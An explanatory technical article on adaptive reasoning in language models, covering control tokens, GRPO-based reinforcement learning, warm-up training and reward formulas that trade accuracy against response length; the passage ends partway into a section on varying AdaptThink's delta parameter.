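# Learning when a language model should reason at length and when it should answer briefly: control tokens, reward design and mode collapse

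## Long reasoning, short answers and the training method

Adaptive reasoning is the ability of a language model to vary how much it writes before it answers. The model writes out many intermediate steps for hard questions and answers easy ones straight away. Written reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and programming for models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but these models reason at length about nearly everything, including simple sums. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to choose whether to reason at length on each question. In a characteristic failure of this training, the model often drifts quite early into responding the same way to almost every question. Most of the published experiments use small open models and mathematics problems, so they provide limited evidence about larger models or other kinds of work.

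### Tokens, traces and what they cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it, so the length of a response largely determines how long the user waits.

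A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works towards an answer, trying an approach, abandoning it, starting another, checking the result. In many open models a pair of special tokens marks off the trace, one where it opens and one where it closes, and the stretch between them is the thinking block. The final solution follows, with only the steps that the answer needs. In the long mode, the model writes an extended trace before its answer. In the short mode it writes little or none. (Papers usually call the two modes thinking and no-thinking.)

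*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what researchers call overthinking, in which a model in long mode reasons far more than the question needs. In a school problem, one car is driving at 60 miles per hour when a second passes it at 70, and the question is how far apart they are after two hours. The answer is 20 miles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, wrote more than 2,600 tokens to reach it, including some on whether the faster car was still catching up.

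OpenAI warns developers that its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and it bills them as output although the user never sees them. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that rate, a 300-token answer costs 1.5 cents, and a 20,000-token reasoning trace before it adds a dollar. Waiting time may matter more to users than money, but it varies with the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model. For that reason, according to Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, most papers report token counts instead of seconds.

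### When a long trace helps

Three sets of mathematics problems carry most of the evidence:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems, 1,319 in the test set.
- MATH-500 (also written MATH500): 500 problems from high-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 very hard problems a year, so that a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

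Before training, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out where the long mode is worth the extra computation. They sampled 16 responses per mode from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each MATH-500 question, with a generous limit of about 16,000 tokens. For the short mode, they left the thinking block empty by forcing the closing marker as the first token, and the model went on to write a solution. Earlier work had instead filled the block with a fake sentence to indicate that the thinking was over.

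Although this model had learned only from long traces, it did about as well on levels 1 to 3 with an empty block as with full thinking, and slightly better on level 1, while using far fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues also compared the modes on each problem by the share of the 16 responses that were correct. From level 1 to level 4, thinking raised that share on fewer than half of the problems. It clearly helped only on the hard ones.

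Their results for whole benchmarks, before any training, show the size of the trade-off between accuracy and response length. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark | Long mode | Short mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 79.0% (978) | 69.8% (280) |
| | MATH-500 | 80.6% (4,887) | 67.2% (658) |
| | AIME 2024 | 29.4% (12,073) | 14.0% (2,190) |
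| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 87.9% (682) | 85.1% (283) |
| | MATH-500 | 90.2% (3,674) | 80.6% (697) |
| | AIME 2024 | 53.5% (10,306) | 24.2% (1,929) |

The 7B model loses almost ten points on MATH-500 when it skips the trace. Given the pilot's result for levels 1 to 3, nearly all of that loss must come from levels 4 and 5. Using the short mode for every question would therefore lose too much accuracy for the tokens it saves, and the worthwhile savings depend on identifying which questions are easy. That varies with the model. On GSM8K, the smaller model loses nine points without a trace while the 7B model loses three, so no fixed list of easy questions would suit both.

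These are old models by now. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, ran a similar comparison on newer ones that come with a built-in switch between the modes. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with thinking off and 85.0% with it on, at 1,700 tokens against 9,100. On AIME 2025 the order reversed, 53.3% against 70.0%, a difference of five problems out of 30. (Even with thinking off, the model averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME, so an "off" setting does not guarantee a short response.)

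Size alone does not seem to determine how much a model needs its reasoning trace. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, Ning and colleagues found that without thinking, the score of Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, fell only from 73.9% to 72.3%, while that of Seed-OSS-36B fell from 51.5% to 27.0%.

### Who makes the choice

One option is to let the user decide by setting a switch or an effort level before sending the question. This is easy to build and common in commercial models, but the user has to guess how hard the question will be for that model.

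A separate router model can read each question first and send it to the long or the short mode. *Post-Reasoning*, a paper from May 2026, describes one such router. The trainers compare accuracy and the number of tokens used in the two modes, and the router learns to predict the gain from reasoning. When the system is in use, it reasons only if the predicted gain exceeds a threshold or budget.

The model that answers can also decide for itself whether to reason at length, which is the case discussed from here on. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, argue that the right choice depends on the complexity of the question, what the model can do without a reasoning trace, and how much accuracy the user would give up for speed. Reinforcement learning can account for all three, because the model's own successes and failures reflect the question's complexity and the model's ability, and the reward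 can express the user's tradeoff between accuracy and speed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, regard the routing in commercial services as a black box and want open models to have an equivalent that anyone can train.

The model chooses between a long and a short response by generating a control token, usually the first token of its response. This choice is ordinary next-token prediction, so the model assigns a probability to each control token for each question, and training can change those probabilities like any others.

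### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For a language model the acting part is the model itself, under the name of policy. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for a question and $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The policy gives every possible response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

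$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores it. Mathematics is convenient here because a program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0, with no human judge and no second model trained to imitate one.

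The aim is to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, averaged over questions. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, and the checker has no slope to follow, since it only returns 1 or 0. The policy gradient gets round both problems. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

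and one can estimate an expectation by sampling. The recipe is to draw some rollouts, score them, and nudge the parameters so that each rollout's tokens become more probable in proportion to its reward. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, trace this estimator to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient estimate is noisy, and wrong rollouts contribute nothing to it. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline $b$, roughly the expected reward on that question, from each reward. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$. It reduces the noise and gives wrong rollouts a negative weight, so training makes them less probable.

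### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the usual method for language models, trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and most studies of adaptive reasoning start from it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the intuition, the update compares several answers to one question. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

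$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of the rollout receives this same number, the control token included. (The average contains the rollout's own reward, which makes the numerator $(G-1)/G$ of what it would be against the other rollouts alone. The effect is a slightly smaller step.) The objective that training maximises is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

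Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts. The factor $1/|y_i|$ normalises for length and has a large effect on the control token when one mode is many times longer than the other.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a rollout with positive advantage gets no further push up once it exceeds 1.2 times its old probability, and a token in a rollout with negative advantage gets no further push down once it falls below 0.8 times its old probability. Clipping only matters when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, because at the first step every token's ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch, so clipping had no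 effect there.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy, then $D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For example, if a token's probability has risen from 0.5 in the reference model to 0.9 in the current policy, $u$ is about 0.56 and $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.14. With $\beta=0.04$, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty on that token is less than 0.006, which is small compared with advantages that are often around 1.

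Wang and colleagues report that the recipes for two later reasoning models, OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral, leave the KL term out of the formula, and that OLMo 3 also drops the division by the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, and Fang and colleagues used groups of 8.

Suppose the policy produces a group of eight rollouts for one question, four in the long mode and four in the short mode. All four long rollouts are correct, and two of the short ones are. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the group's mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}\approx0.433$.

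| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 long, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 short, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 short, wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The advantages always sum to zero across the group. The average advantage is +0.58 for the long rollouts and −0.58 for the short ones. On this question, the advantages therefore favour the long-mode control token, although nobody has labelled the question as hard.

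Dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions more weight relative to those of medium difficulty. If seven of the eight rollouts are correct, for example, the standard deviation falls to 0.331, and the one wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of the plain difference of −0.875. Fang and colleagues use the plain difference to avoid this, because their training questions vary a good deal in difficulty.

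If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The same happens when all eight are wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the common practice of discarding such groups and training only on questions with mixed results. For adaptive reasoning, that would discard the most useful cases. If the model always answers a question correctly in both modes, it should answer briefly, but a reward for correctness alone gives the four short rollouts the same reward as four long ones that used ten times as many tokens.

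## The control token and how a model acquires two modes

Before any reward can teach a model when to reason at length, the model has to produce both long and short responses. If every rollout in a group is long, the group can't show whether a short answer would have been enough. Each response also needs a control token, which marks the response's mode and has a probability that training can raise or lower.

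### How one token changes the whole response

Write $c$ for the control token and $a$ for the rest of the response. Fang and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

$$\underbrace{\pi_\theta(c,a\mid x)}_{\text{whole response}}=\underbrace{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}_{\text{choice of mode}}\;\underbrace{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)}_{\text{text that follows}}$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model opens its response to question $x$ with $c$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)$ is the probability of the text that follows, given the question and the control token. The equation holds exactly for the first token of any response, since it only separates the first term from the product of token probabilities. We call $c$ a control token because the second factor differs greatly between the two values of $c$. An ordinary reasoning model probably writes much the same trace whether it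 starts with "Okay" or "Alright". In a model with two modes, one opening token leads to thousands of tokens of working and the other to a few lines.

Every later token depends on $c$, so changing the probability of $c$ moves the model between two complete ways of responding. Let $p$ be the probability of the long mode, $q_L$ and $q_S$ the chances of a correct answer in the long and the short mode, and $T_L$ and $T_S$ the average lengths. Then

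$$P(\text{correct})=p\,q_L+(1-p)\,q_S,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{length}]=p\,T_L+(1-p)\,T_S$$

On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averages 90.2% accuracy and 3,674 tokens in the long mode, and 80.6% and 697 tokens in the short mode. If $p$ were 0.9 on every question, the model would average 89.2% and about 3,400 tokens. At 0.1, it would average 81.6% and about 1,000. If the model always takes its most probable token instead of sampling, moving $p$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the entire response from short to long. A constant $p$ only trades accuracy for tokens. Learning helps by making $p$ high where $q_L$ is well above $q_S$ and low elsewhere.

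*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) defines the aim generally as picking, for each question, the mode whose distribution over answers has the higher expected utility. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) gives some empirical support for treating this choice as a single token, reporting that in existing models with two modes, the token that switches the mode alone determines whether reasoning begins. But the same parameters compute both the choice of mode and the answer, so an update aimed at the choice can still disturb the answers.

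### What the control token looks like

Fang and colleagues use two dedicated tokens, "short" and "think", and the model generates one of them at the start of its response. Zhang and colleagues add no tokens and instead use the closing marker that they forced in their pilot study as the control token. A response that starts with this marker is in the short mode, and a response that starts with any other token is in the long mode, so the probability of the long mode is one minus the probability that the marker comes first.

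Other models use the labels /think and /no_think, whose position determines whether the model or the user chooses the mode. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), the model generates the label at the start of its response, so reinforcement learning can act on it. More often the label goes into the prompt, as *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes for models such as Qwen3. The label is then part of $x$, and the model has only learned to follow the user's choice.

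Kim and colleagues use the least conspicuous control tokens, with one newline after the opening marker for the long mode and two for the short mode. Qwen3 has a separate token for the double newline, so this is still a choice between two tokens. (In Exaone 4, LG's model, the short-mode prefix is the long-mode token repeated, so the modes differ only at the second token.) To test whether the choice of prefix matters, Kim and colleagues replaced the newlines with instruction sentences of 20 to 30 tokens on Qwen3-8B. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy in mathematics was 62.0% with newlines and 61.8% and 61.5% with two different sentences, at nearly equal think rates. The choice of prefix seems nearly arbitrary, as long as training ties it to a mode.

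*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the long mode as a tool. Language models can call outside programs, such as a calculator, by generating a tool call. Here a model that reads images and text either answers directly or calls a "thinking tool". This virtual tool computes nothing and only returns an instruction to reason before answering, after which the model continues generating. The factorisation is the same, with the tool call in place of $c$.

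The choice can also be among more than two modes. The model in *Learning When to Think* (2026) begins its response with NoThink, Short or Long. By default, NoThink responses are limited to 1,024 tokens and Short responses to 3,000, while Long responses have no cap.

### Length penalties, early stopping and routers

Choosing a mode differs from training a model to prefer shorter responses. Zhang and colleagues object that a model trained this way still produces a trace for every question. They tested three such training methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On GSM8K, the methods cut its average response from 978 tokens to 804, 709 and 586, with accuracy at 77% to 78%. The original model with an empty thinking block averaged 280 tokens and 69.8% accuracy. Training for brevity therefore kept most of the model's accuracy, but even the shortest of the three averages was more than twice the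 length of responses without a trace.

Another approach is to begin a trace on every question and learn when to end it. *Settle* (2026) reports 40.4% fewer tokens than a simpler method that adjusts the closing token, at about the same accuracy. A stopping rule can use what the model has worked out so far, while the choice of mode depends on the question alone. But a control token lets the model skip the whole trace when a brief answer is enough. The two can be combined by applying early stopping inside the long mode.

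A router selects the reasoning mode, as a control token does, but from outside the model. Fang and colleagues compared their trained model, Thinkless, with a separate 7B model that rated each question's difficulty.

| Benchmark | Router: accuracy, tokens, think rate | Thinkless: accuracy, tokens, think rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.9%, 563, 2% | 84.2%, 624, 13% |
| MATH-500 | 79.5%, 2,748, 25% | 81.8%, 2,555, 52% |
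| AIME 2024 | 16.7%, 9,296, 47% | 27.3%, 7,099, 100% |

The router did slightly better on the easy questions. On AIME it sent more than half of the problems to the short mode, although even the long mode solved only 28% before training. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the router lacked information about the model it serves. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one router, which was not trained on the results of the two modes.

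### Warm-up with two teachers

Thinkless starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long traces by default. A warm-up stage trains it to imitate two teacher models, one for each mode. The long answers come from open datasets of responses by the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Fang and colleagues generated short answers to the same questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that writes concise solutions. They put the matching control token before each answer and fine-tuned the starting model on the paired answers for one pass, truncating examples at about 16,000 tokens.

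Each question appears in the training data once with each control token, so the loss on that token is $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to one of the two tokens. This loss is smallest at $p=1/2$, so the model should learn to choose each mode about half the time on every question, easy or hard. Fang and colleagues want this balance so that both modes appear in the rollouts when reinforcement learning begins.

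The warm-up model chooses a mode at random, so the researchers inserted the control token by hand to measure each mode separately. The model's sample code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also inserts the token, using a true-or-false setting to select the mode. The results before reinforcement learning follow, with average token counts in brackets. The "Before" column shows results for the untrained 1.5B model in the long mode and the short-answer teacher in the short mode.

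| Benchmark | Mode | Before | OpenR1, 97K | OpenThoughts, 114K | OpenThoughts, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Long | 83.5% (1,919) | 83.8% (3,423) | 80.4% (2,427) | 82.5% (2,363) |
| | Short | 85.7% (447) | 79.9% (433) | 78.9% (449) | 82.0% (441) |
| MATH-500 | Long | 86.1% (5,675) | 83.4% (6,780) | 82.8% (6,430) | 83.6% (6,209) |
| | Short | 76.0% (721) | 72.1% (1,004) | 71.4% (1,004) | 72.8% (989) |
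| AIME 2024 | Long | 28.0% (18,063) | 29.3% (18,880) | 26.0% (17,964) | 30.7% (18,685) |
| | Short | 11.3% (1,128) | 7.3% (3,023) | 8.0% (3,807) | 8.0% (3,977) |

OpenR1 contains only mathematics, with verified solutions. The 114K version of OpenThoughts also covers science and programming. The 1M version is much larger and includes both of the other datasets.

On MATH-500, the long mode lost 2.5 to 3.3 points, and the short mode ended 3 to 5 points below its teacher. The differences on AIME amount to about one problem out of 30, which is too small to interpret. The long traces also grew on easy questions. With OpenR1, the average on GSM8K rose from 1,919 tokens to 3,423, so the warm-up left the model with more overthinking for reinforcement learning to remove. Increasing the number of examples from 114,000 to a million recovered less than one point in the long mode on MATH-500, though it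 gained three points in the short mode on GSM8K. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the loss and suggest merging models or lighter fine-tuning as remedies.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* follows the same plan on a larger scale, with two strong teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3-0324. It keeps only answers that pass an automatic check, which leaves about 600,000 examples for each mode.

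It is debatable whether the long and short training answers should be to the same questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40,000 examples and got clearly shorter responses in the short mode when the long and short answers came from different questions. Accuracy barely changed, at 84% against 85% in the long mode and 61% against 62% in the short mode. However, they put the mode label in the prompt, so the model never has to choose a mode and $p$ doesn't need to be balanced. Without paired answers, a model that generates its own control token could learn to associate certain kinds of question with one mode before it has any evidence about which mode works better.

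They also found that teaching reasoning first and mixing in short answers afterwards helps. With 20,000 examples, this order cut short-mode responses on MATH-500 to 870 tokens, from 2,214 when they mixed both from the start. Thinkless gets some of this benefit without having to teach reasoning first, since its starting model already reasons.

### Training data from the model itself

Kim and colleagues avoid outside teachers where they can. They force the model into each mode in turn on questions from OpenR1-Math, sample several answers, keep those that are correct and in the right format, and fine-tune the model on 20,000 per mode. A question can be used even if it has a correct answer in only one mode. They continue training only while accuracy under the model's default prompt stays within a set tolerance of its starting value, and one round was usually enough.

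The model is imitating its own answers, so it has little to unlearn. On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over MATH-500 and two years of AIME went from 78.6% to 78.1% in the long mode and stayed at 43.4% in the short mode. At this stage, the model's choice between modes was still close to random. The first equation above predicts that choosing at random, at the think rate observed on each benchmark, would score 90.8% on MATH-500, 54.4% on AIME 2024 and 46.8% on AIME 2025. The model's own choices scored 90.6%, 54.0% and 46.7%.

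This route assumes that the starting model already has both modes, as Qwen3 and Exaone 4 do. The distilled DeepSeek models have only one, so Kim and colleagues had to use outside answers, with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as the teacher for the short mode. The results were much worse. The 7B model's long-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.2% to 43.5% after one pass through the data. They report that the 1.5B model's long-mode accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.2% to 75.1%. However, elsewhere they give the same 75.1% as the model's score when it chose its own mode and reasoned at length on only 38% of questions, so it is unclear how much its long mode declined.

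Training on self-generated data also takes less compute. Kim and colleagues estimate training compute for an 8B model at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, with every example at full length. Their smallest warm-up, 8,000 examples, then takes about $6\times10^{18}$ operations, and the warm-up they attribute to Thinkless takes about $4\times10^{20}$. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the estimate leaves out the compute used to sample the answers and assumes 334,000 examples for Thinkless, a number that matches none of the three datasets in the table.

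### Two modes from a large mixed dataset

Tencent's R-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, acquired its two modes in the last stage of its general training, called bi-mode annealing. This stage used 16.4 million examples covering mathematics, charts, documents, code and general knowledge. About 5.5 million had a reasoning trace, and the other 10.9 million had an empty thinking block followed by a direct answer.

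A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, sorted the questions. It made eight attempts at each question whose answer a program could check, and the question went into the long-mode set if all eight failed. For open-ended questions, it judged from the text whether they needed reasoning. Unlike the Thinkless pairs, this data contains information about when to reason, so one might expect a model trained on it to learn when to use each mode as well as the modes themselves.

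The annealed model did not choose well between its two modes. On six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, it averaged 56.1% when forced into the long mode and 42.0% when forced into the short mode. When it chose the mode itself, it scored 43.2%, about what it would get by reasoning on a random tenth of the questions. The developers attribute this to the two-to-one majority of direct answers, and they rely on a later stage of reinforcement learning to correct it. The sorting may also have contributed, since it was based on what was hard for a different, larger model.

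Training on the mixture improved the long mode, which averaged 69.5% over seven benchmarks, against 65.4% after training on the reasoning examples alone, though the mixture was also three times as large. The short mode did slightly worse, scoring 62.0% against 64.4% for a model trained only on direct answers. Few academic groups could afford this method, but it is the only one here that taught both modes well beyond mathematics and code.

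### Starting without a warm-up

Some reasoning models already have a short mode that a small change to the prompt can trigger. In *Learning When to Think* (not the 2026 paper with three modes), Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) added an ellipsis to the prompt, just after the marker that opens the thinking block. Without further training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B then sometimes closed the block at once and sometimes wrote a full trace. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.2% and its average response length fell from 10,633 tokens to 7,453.

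The switching did not depend on difficulty. Tu and colleagues divided MATH-500 into eight levels by how often the model solved each problem, and the share of responses without a trace was roughly the same at every level. Instructing the model to decide by the question's difficulty made no meaningful difference. The averages are also consistent with random switching. With thinking suppressed, the model scored 37.5% with 2,528 tokens, so the ellipsis result lies about 60% of the way from the short mode to the long one in both accuracy and tokens.

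The same calculation for the 7B model gives 96%, so the ellipsis hardly ever triggered the short mode. On Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had more reinforcement learning, the ellipsis reduced the average response only from 9,053 tokens to 8,933. The ellipsis is easy to add, but it relies on a starting model whose response pattern is not too fixed. Tu and colleagues later got short responses from both 7B models by adjusting the rewards during training so that neither mode took over.

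Zhang and colleagues also skip the warm-up. Their starting models almost never close the thinking block immediately, so they force that token in half of the training samples. This assumes only that the model can answer without a trace, which their pilot study had shown for the easier problems. The short mode starts out weaker, however. On MATH-500 the 1.5B model scored 67.2% with an empty block, against 71% to 73% for the short mode that Thinkless learned from its teacher, at roughly 350 more tokens per answer. (The two groups used different evaluation settings, so the gap is approximate.)

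*Switch-Reasoner* and the three-mode *Learning When to Think* rely on a prompt that contains a description of the options and instructions to pick one. This method needs no prepared data, but the model must already follow instructions well enough to use each option sometimes.

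## Rewards that prefer a correct short answer

A reward for correctness alone doesn't favour the short mode when both modes answer correctly, so researchers add a preference for it. This preference must be weaker than the preference for a correct answer, or the model will skip reasoning on questions that need it. Each reward formula implies a break-even point, which is the accuracy the short mode needs for its average reward to match the long mode's. Formulas that look similar can have very different break-even points on hard questions.

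### Thinkless: a discount on correct long answers

Fang and colleagues use three reward values:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{correct, short mode}\\ 1-\gamma & \text{correct, long mode}\\ -1 & \text{wrong, either mode}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The short premium is $\gamma$. As before, let $q_S$ and $q_L$ be the chances of a correct answer in the short and the long mode. The average rewards are

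$$\text{short: } q_S-(1-q_S)=2q_S-1,\qquad \text{long: } (1-\gamma)q_L-(1-q_L)=(2-\gamma)q_L-1$$

so the short mode earns more when

$$q_S>\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)q_L$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the short mode's accuracy must exceed 95% of the long mode's. If the long mode solves a question 80% of the time, the short mode has to solve it more than 76% of the time.

The accuracy the short mode needs depends as much on the penalty for wrong answers as on the premium. If a wrong answer earned 0 instead of −1, the short mode would need only $(1-\gamma)$ of the long mode's accuracy, or 90% in the example. The penalty roughly doubles the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, so the same premium offsets half as much lost accuracy. With the −1 penalty, the short mode always needs at least half of the long mode's accuracy, because $\gamma$ is below 1.

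### AdaptThink: short answers under an accuracy constraint

Zhang and colleagues start from a goal and derive the reward from it. They want as many short responses as possible, provided that accuracy does not fall below that of the reference model. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is in the short mode and 0 otherwise, and let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

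where $q_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's accuracy on question $x$. They move the constraint into the objective as a penalty term with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)+\lambda\,(R(x,y)-q_{\text{ref}}(x))\big]$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best. With $\delta=1/\lambda$, the quantity inside the brackets becomes the advantage:

$$A(x,y)=\delta\,s(y)+R(x,y)-q_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

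Before training, they sample 16 responses per question from the frozen reference model and use the share of correct ones, $q_{\text{ref}}(x)$, as the baseline instead of the group's average. They do not divide by the standard deviation. If the reference model solves a question 80% of the time and $\delta=0.05$, a correct short response gets +0.25 and a correct long one +0.20, while a wrong short response gets −0.75 and a wrong long one −0.80.

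The average advantage is $q_S+\delta-q_{\text{ref}}$ in the short mode and $q_L-q_{\text{ref}}$ in the long mode. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training raises the probability of the short mode only when

$$q_S+\delta>q_L\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_S+\delta>q_{\text{ref}}$$

The short mode may be at most $\delta$ less accurate than the long mode, and at most $\delta$ less accurate than the reference model. The first condition probably affects training more. The reference accuracy is a baseline that is the same for every response, so it leaves the gradient unchanged on average and should matter only through clipping and sampling noise. Also, the second condition is stricter than the first only where the long mode has become less accurate than it was before training.

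The derivation shows how $\delta$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and short responses. A value of 0.05 corresponds to $\lambda=20$, so losing one percentage point of accuracy is worthwhile if the share of short responses rises by at least 20 percentage points. Solving the original problem would mean adjusting $\lambda$ until the constraint held, but Zhang and colleagues fix $\delta$ in advance, so nothing guarantees that accuracy stays at the reference level.

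### Proportional and additive tolerance

Under Thinkless, the short mode can lose a fixed proportion of the long mode's accuracy and still earn the same average reward, while under AdaptThink it can lose a fixed number of percentage points. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the short mode breaks even at 95% accuracy under both methods on a question that the long mode always solves. The table compares the two methods on four invented questions, assuming that the reference model is as accurate as the long mode. Each of the last two columns gives the short mode's break-even accuracy, then the mode with the higher average reward and its lead.

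| Question | Long accuracy | Short accuracy | Thinkless | AdaptThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 97% | 95%; short, by 0.04 | 95%; short, by 0.02 |
| Middling | 60% | 40% | 57%; long, by 0.34 | 55%; long, by 0.15 |
| Hard | 10% | 6% | 9.5%; long, by 0.07 | 5%; short, by 0.01 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0% | 0%; no difference | none; short, by 0.05 |

On the hard question, the short mode gives 40% fewer correct answers than the long mode, but AdaptThink still favors it because accuracy falls by only four percentage points. With $\delta=0.05$, AdaptThink favors the short mode on any question that the long mode solves less than 5% of the time, even if the short mode never solves it.

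On the unsolvable question, every Thinkless reward is −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under AdaptThink, a wrong short response gets +0.05 and a wrong long one gets 0, so training favors short responses to questions the model can't solve. This is defensible because a 16,000-token trace that ends in a wrong answer wastes compute. The risk is that the model can't tell precisely which questions it can't solve, and may also answer briefly when a long trace would have reached the right answer.

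The difference arises because AdaptThink gives $\delta$ to wrong short answers as well as correct ones. If only correct short answers earned it, the condition would be $q_S(1+\delta)>q_L$, which is proportional again. *When2Think* (2026) restricts its efficiency bonus to correct answers. *When2Think* also tested a separate bonus for skipping the trace, but larger values tended to lower validation accuracy, and the final method uses a single coefficient for both modes.

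Other designs instead encourage long reasoning on questions that the model can't solve. *AdaThinking-E* sorts each mode's accuracy into a low, medium or high tier and encourages the long mode when both modes are in the low tier. *ADaPT* (2026) encourages thinking whenever the short mode's accuracy is below a threshold. These rules use more tokens on questions that the model will still get wrong, but they keep it trying on those it may learn to solve.

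### What happened when Zhang and colleagues varied δ

Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with six values of $\delta$ on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems. The changes below are relative to the original model in the long mode, averaged equally over the three benchmarks.

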